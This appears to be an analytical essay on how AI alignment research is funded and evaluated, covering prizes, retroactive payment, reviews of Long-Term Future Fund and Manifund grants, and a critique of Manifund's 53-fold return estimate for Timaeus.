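A prize from the fund might persuade an established researcher to spend a month on corrigibility, but unlike a grant, it won't pay a newcomer's rent while they learn the subject. The recipients in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* include an undergraduate, a physician and a robotics entrepreneur changing careers. Many were new to the field, and most had little finished work on corrigibility that could have won a prize. Harms wrote in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that moving someone permanently into alignment would matter far more than the project a grant paid for.

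A much larger prize is aimed at AI companies, which don't need the money in advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5m to $20m for leading AI companies to start inspecting each other for security risks before they release new models. Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5m, and another $5m if other funders contribute $10m. The fund will also consider ordinary grants to support planned inspections.

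Outside alignment, the Vesuvius Challenge pays people to help read ancient scrolls carbonised by a volcanic eruption. It offers $1m for making a complete scroll readable, which nobody had won when it published *$33.5K awarded in July*. It also pays for smaller contributions along the way, many of them software fixes and tools for checking data. These frequent small prizes give contributors some income, and everyone can see whether the main goal has been reached, which is true of few alignment problems.

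### Which alignment work could be paid for this way?

Hypercerts points out that retroactive payment is useful only if people know more after the work than before it. For example, a grant is simpler for an event that will almost certainly go as planned. For retroactive payment, the result also has to become clear fairly soon, and the work shouldn't be able to do much harm.

Software tools, datasets and attempts to reproduce published results often meet these conditions, because other researchers can see within a year or so whether they are useful. So do pilot courses, if someone tracks what the students do next. Some theory would qualify too, since a funder could offer to pay for a proof of a named conjecture, and a computer can check the proof the same day. But such an offer wouldn't help anyone work out which problems to pose.

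Retroactive payment suits open-ended theory much less well. It could easily take four or five years to tell whether a new idea in alignment is valuable, which is as long as the Howard Hughes investigators took to pull ahead. To wait that long, the example investor would need to be paid more than the result is worth. The effect of early money for a research group such as Timaeus is easier to estimate once the group has a record, but the founders needed the money years before that.

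The need for income also affects how much risk people take. In Manso's model, protection from early failure and reward for later success encourage exploration. A certificate should provide both, because the researcher keeps the investor's money if the project fails and earns more from any retained shares if it succeeds. A prize provides only the reward. Professors and company employees have salaries, so they can try for a prize with a project that is unlikely to succeed, but an independent researcher living on savings would be wiser to choose one that is likely to win something.

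One compromise is to fund the work with a modest grant and add a prize if it goes well, which is how Harms hopes his fund will operate. Funders already do something similar for grantmakers when they replenish the budgets that paid for successful speculation grants.

Certificates might still deserve a better test. Manifund has pointed to purchase commitments for vaccines and carbon removal, in which buyers promised large sums before anyone had a product to sell. An alignment funder could commit a fixed amount in writing instead of expressing interest. It could also publish what it would have paid for the results of its past grants, as one of Alexander's reviewers suggested, to give investors some basis for guessing what a success is worth.

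## What became of funded projects

Alignment funders have published little about the results of past grants, and a funder can't price results without knowing what they were. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS and is one of Manifund's regrantors, wrote on Manifund that he knew of very little public analysis of what AI safety organisations achieve. The main exceptions are an outsider's review of 23 early grants and some accounts by funders and critics of individual projects.

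### Twenty-three early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the researcher Nuño Sempere looked up the people and groups that the fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after each grant. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, then judged whether the project had done what the fund hoped, or something equally valuable if the plan had changed. He aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

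| Outcome | Grants | Money | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) | $48,000 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** | **$35,000** |

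Eleven grants did at least as well as expected and six did worse. Sempere could find little about the other six, so the share of successes could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. (He mentions a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is lower than his table implies.) The six grants he could find little about were the largest on average, so it is unclear what more than a third of the money achieved. He first suspected that these projects had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

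Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund paid him the same amount each year, each view cost about 8 cents. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that the grant's value depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure.

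The other was a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, the grant kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and ran 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

These ratings compare each project with what people expected of it, so they are a poor measure of how much good the grants did in total. A modest project that goes to plan gets a better rating than an ambitious one that falls short, even if the ambitious one achieved more. One of the 23 grants could have produced nearly all the value without changing the table. For the same reason, the ratings are a poor test of how much risk the fund took. Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, then thought it might be about right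 for a fund seeking a few big wins. A reader of the review thought instead that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious.

Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. He suggests that people often pursue a direction for free, show they can do it, and get paid later. If so, a funder that relies on past work will choose more reliable projects but miss people who can't afford to work unpaid. His method may also explain part of the pattern, since people with a track record usually have a website or a following, which makes their later work easier to find.

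In later comments, Sempere added that individuals had done better than organisations, although there were few organisations. Most individual researchers produced something with their grants, and conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. Only one of the grants was for learning new skills, so the review provides almost no evidence about training grants, which made up about a quarter of the fund's listed grants in later years.

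The sample is also a poor guide to alignment funding for other reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) split the cost of one grant with another fund because some of the research was about effective altruism. It also supported the research organisation Ought in both rounds, while noting that Ought was limited more by hiring than by money. If an organisation like that does well, the grant may have contributed little to its success. Sempere's ratings were also one person's opinion, and he knew who had funded the work.

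### A game that never appeared

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the forum post *Review of past grants* found no sign of the game apart from the fund's own record of the grant.

The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He also pointed out that most new software ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good engineer's time at market rates.

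The fund already required progress reports every six months, and its staff believed the developer had put in the promised hours. But it had paid the whole sum without tying any of it to results. Paying in stages might have limited the loss, though agreeing on suitable milestones can double the time needed to evaluate an application. That could easily be worthwhile for a $100,000 grant, but probably not for a $3,000 one.

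Finishing the game would not have been enough to show that the grant had succeeded. Commenters compared it with an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of the paperclip game. Another had played it some months before reading the book that changed their priorities, and thought the game had made the book easier to understand. Asking people only what had convinced them would miss that effect.

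The post uses this grant as an example and says many others were worse, but doesn't count them. One bad grant can't show how often the fund's grants fail. The quarterly reports that EA Funds has promised for the fund's successor would be more useful if they also covered what happened to earlier grants.

### Manifund's favourites and misfits

Manifund has published its own opinions of some regrants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025), who had recently joined Manifund's staff, picked three he liked and three he thought suited the programme less well. He described these opinions as low-confidence.

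Richardson's favourites were a research project that became Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk, and an annual survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. ChinaTalk ran part-time on $35,000 a year before regrantors gave it about the same amount. It later doubled its subscribers to more than 50,000 and hired more staff. Leech's survey got $9,000 from two regrantors, which helped it attract another $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors. The finished survey received about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was.

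The three misfits were:

| Recipient | Amount | Richardson's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety | $250,000 | The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the center |
| Epoch AI, for a confidential test of AI abilities | $200,000 | Epoch had other funders, and the test might speed up AI progress |
| SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management | $100,000 | It might be growing too fast for its leaders' experience |

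These objections are to how the money was given, and none of the three projects had failed. AI Frontiers was only two weeks old, so it was far too early to judge. Manifund's Austin Chen noticed that the grants that fit poorly tended to be for $100,000 or more, from one very busy regrantor to an established organisation.

Those warning signs don't reliably identify bad grants, even by Manifund's standards. Its 2026 list of best regrants includes $190,000 from Hendrycks alone for the test of hazardous knowledge, and $335,000 for Apollo Research, which already had about $2m from larger funders. Manifund chose the list partly by asking an AI model to rank its past regrants. Using Timaeus as its main example, Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme, because most of the value of giving comes from a few big wins.

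### Timaeus, from regrants to a $160m organisation

Timaeus began in 2023 as a plan for six months of research on "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The researchers thought much of this structure might appear in sudden changes, called phase transitions, and that detecting them could help prevent models from acquiring dangerous abilities. They wanted to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, so the grant was clearly exploratory.

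| Date | Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Regrants |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 | Pooled rounds |
| 2024 | Donors through Manifund | $80,680 | Regrant and donations |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2m and $1.5m | Large grants |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160m | Large grant |

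The table leaves out some smaller support, including grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund attributes the whole $455,000 in late 2023 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), $29,400 of it came through Lightspeed, a separate programme with the same main donor.

The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS, and two other regrantors added money partly because Hubinger had endorsed the project. In *Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) introduced the organisation that October and said they could use another $500,000. They had most of it within months.

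Timaeus originally expected all structure in models to form in distinct steps. In its early research, it found that larger models develop in more gradual stages, but concluded that enough structure still forms in distinct steps for its approach to be useful. By the start of 2025 it had grown from four people to eight, with about $2.5m for the year.

Even this success had trouble raising money along the way. In 2024 the group asked for $670,000 for four projects applying its methods to practical safety problems. It received $80,680, or 12%. As Hoogland explained in the final update to Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the group didn't try to complete all four, because of the missing money and because its priorities changed:

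- A new kind of safety test turned into a project that the group never published, though some of the ideas went into a later paper.
- The group never built its proposed detector for hidden "backdoors" in models. Someone else completed a similar project using a related method.
- Work on why training favours simple solutions led to a position paper and is still continuing.
- The group dropped a study of how long prompts can defeat a model's safeguards, but studied related questions later.

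This is one of the few public records of how a funding shortage affected what an alignment group attempted. It also shows why proposals are an unreliable guide to what grants pay for. Someone classifying the $80,680 by its description would count four applied projects, but the group finished none of them as planned.

In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. The path from a six-month experiment to a $160m organisation closely matches the theory of staged funding.

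### Testing the 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) asked what the first regrants would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160m, or $32m, and compared this with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

$32m / $599,700 = 53.4

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,200 would have become $7.6m, more than the $5.2m that Manifund's regranting had cost up to then. Fairly small changes to the assumptions make a big difference to this result.

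| Assumption | Return | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's estimate | 53 times | $7.6m |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 times | $3.8m |
| Timaeus gets 57% of the credit | 152 times | $21.8m |
| Only the guaranteed $108m counts | 36 times | $5.16m |
| Each later round sells 20% of the "company" | 27 times | $3.9m |

The 20% share is a guess. Four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus, which would justify 57% if all the founders mattered equally. But Resolution's research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI, and Coefficient Giving mentioned only Irving when it described the grant. For the amount credited to Timaeus to cover Manifund's regranting budget, its share must be at least 13.6% of the whole grant, or slightly more than 20% if only the guaranteed money counts.

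Manifund's calculation also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that donors buy the same share of Timaeus, s, in each year's round. After the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would still own (1 − s)³ of their original stake. If s is 20%, they would keep 51% of it, and their return would fall from 53 times to 27 times. If s is more than about 12%, the regrants would not repay the whole budget.

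A more basic problem is that Manifund's formula counts a grant, which is a cost, as a return. Investors pay more for a company when they expect it to earn more, so its price is some evidence of its value. The $160m is the amount Coefficient Giving was willing to spend on Resolution, and if it had spent $320m on the same research, the formula would have doubled the return. Coefficient Giving's total commitments to technical safety and related work also rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and dividing by that increase reduces the 53-fold return to about nine.

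The research has yet to prove useful in practice. Resolution wrote at its launch that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory, which would include Timaeus, had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. The $7.6m therefore measures other funders' confidence rather than practical results. This doesn't make the early grants a mistake, since theory can take years to become useful.

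It is also uncertain how much of this would have happened without Manifund. In their original Manifund proposal, the researchers disclosed that they had already applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which later gave them money. Richardson thinks they would probably have received that funding anyway. Hoogland says the regrants let them start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" that public support from known experts helped them raise money afterwards. These are real benefits, but much smaller than if Timaeus would not have existed without the regrants.

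Manifund chose Timaeus as an example because it had done so well, and says it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that succeeded. If a funder with no skill made 50 equal grants, each with a 2% chance of returning 50 times its cost and a 98% chance of returning nothing, it would on average only get its money back. But it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one 50-fold success, so most such funders could point to a similar success.

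Manifund is right that one big enough success can pay for many failures, and it compared the return with the cost of all its regranting. Timaeus is good evidence that a regrantor can recognise a promising group early, but the 53-fold figure is too fragile to show that the whole programme was worth its cost.

### Neuronpedia

The first Timaeus regrants were mid-sized in total, but Neuronpedia's first funding was a micro-grant of $2,500, made through Manifund in July 2023. Neuronpedia was originally going to be a game, but it became a set of free tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the insides of AI models. It later raised money from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to Manifund's two accounts of its regranting.

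Joseph Bloom received his $25,000 regrant in the same month and later collaborated with Neuronpedia. He also used the grant to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability research. The two small grants supported work that became more useful in combination, which neither applicant could have promised in a proposal.

An evaluator who checked only whether the game appeared would count Neuronpedia's change of plan as a failure. Sempere's rule, which accepts something equally valuable, handles this better but requires more judgement. It is also hard to say how much the $2,500 contributed. It could have paid for only a few weeks of anybody's time, so it may have helped mainly by bringing the project to the attention of people with more money.

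### What a sound evaluation would need

An evaluation of grants needs a comparison group, ideally applicants whom the funder only just rejected. If a funder scores proposals and supports those above 6 out of 10, a proposal at 6.1 is probably much like one at 5.9, so later differences between applicants just above and just below the cutoff are mostly due to the money. There are many such applicants. In 2022–23 the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants and accepted half of the applications that it didn't reject at first sight, according to Bergal and colleagues. That implies it turned down about 330 applicants after proper consideration.

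Some of those people will have found money elsewhere, and the evaluator has to allow for that. Suppose that two years later 50% of funded applicants and 38% of rejected ones are doing alignment research, and that 40% of the rejected group got a similar grant from someone else. Only 60% of the rejected group went without, so the effect of a grant is about 12/0.6 = 20 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

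This comparison works best for common outcomes, such as finishing a project or staying in the field. If one grant in 100 leads to something like Timaeus, there is a 45% chance that a group of 80 contains none. The strongest applicants are also far from the cut-off, so a funder would learn little about them from the comparison. To learn about rare successes, a funder would need to follow every grant for many years and publish the full list, including the failures.

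People rating the results shouldn't know who funded the work or whether the applicant got the grant. In a field this small they will recognise some projects anyway, so it would help to use several raters from outside the funder's network and ask them which projects they recognised. Raters also need to see unpublished work, or they will repeat Sempere's problem of treating a project without a website as one without results.

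The funder should fix the follow-up dates before it makes the grants, because otherwise it will tend to check when the news is good. At the end of 2024, Timaeus's latest proposal had raised 12% of its target, but by the summer of 2026 Timaeus was Manifund's greatest success. Checks after two and five years would catch both quick results and the slower gains that appeared among the Howard Hughes investigators.

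To find out whether regrants or large grants work better, evaluators would also have to follow similar applicants who received grants on different terms and record each applicant's other income.

Sempere kept most of his assessments private because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might have been wrong about them. A funder could avoid that harm by publishing totals for each type of grant and showing individual ratings only to the grantees concerned.

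Cost is less of an obstacle. A commenter on *Review of past grants* suggested spending 2% of a fund's grant money on an outside evaluator, who might review three years of grants in four to six months. Two percent of all Manifund's regranting up to 2026 would have been about $104,000, less than the regrantors first gave to Timaeus.
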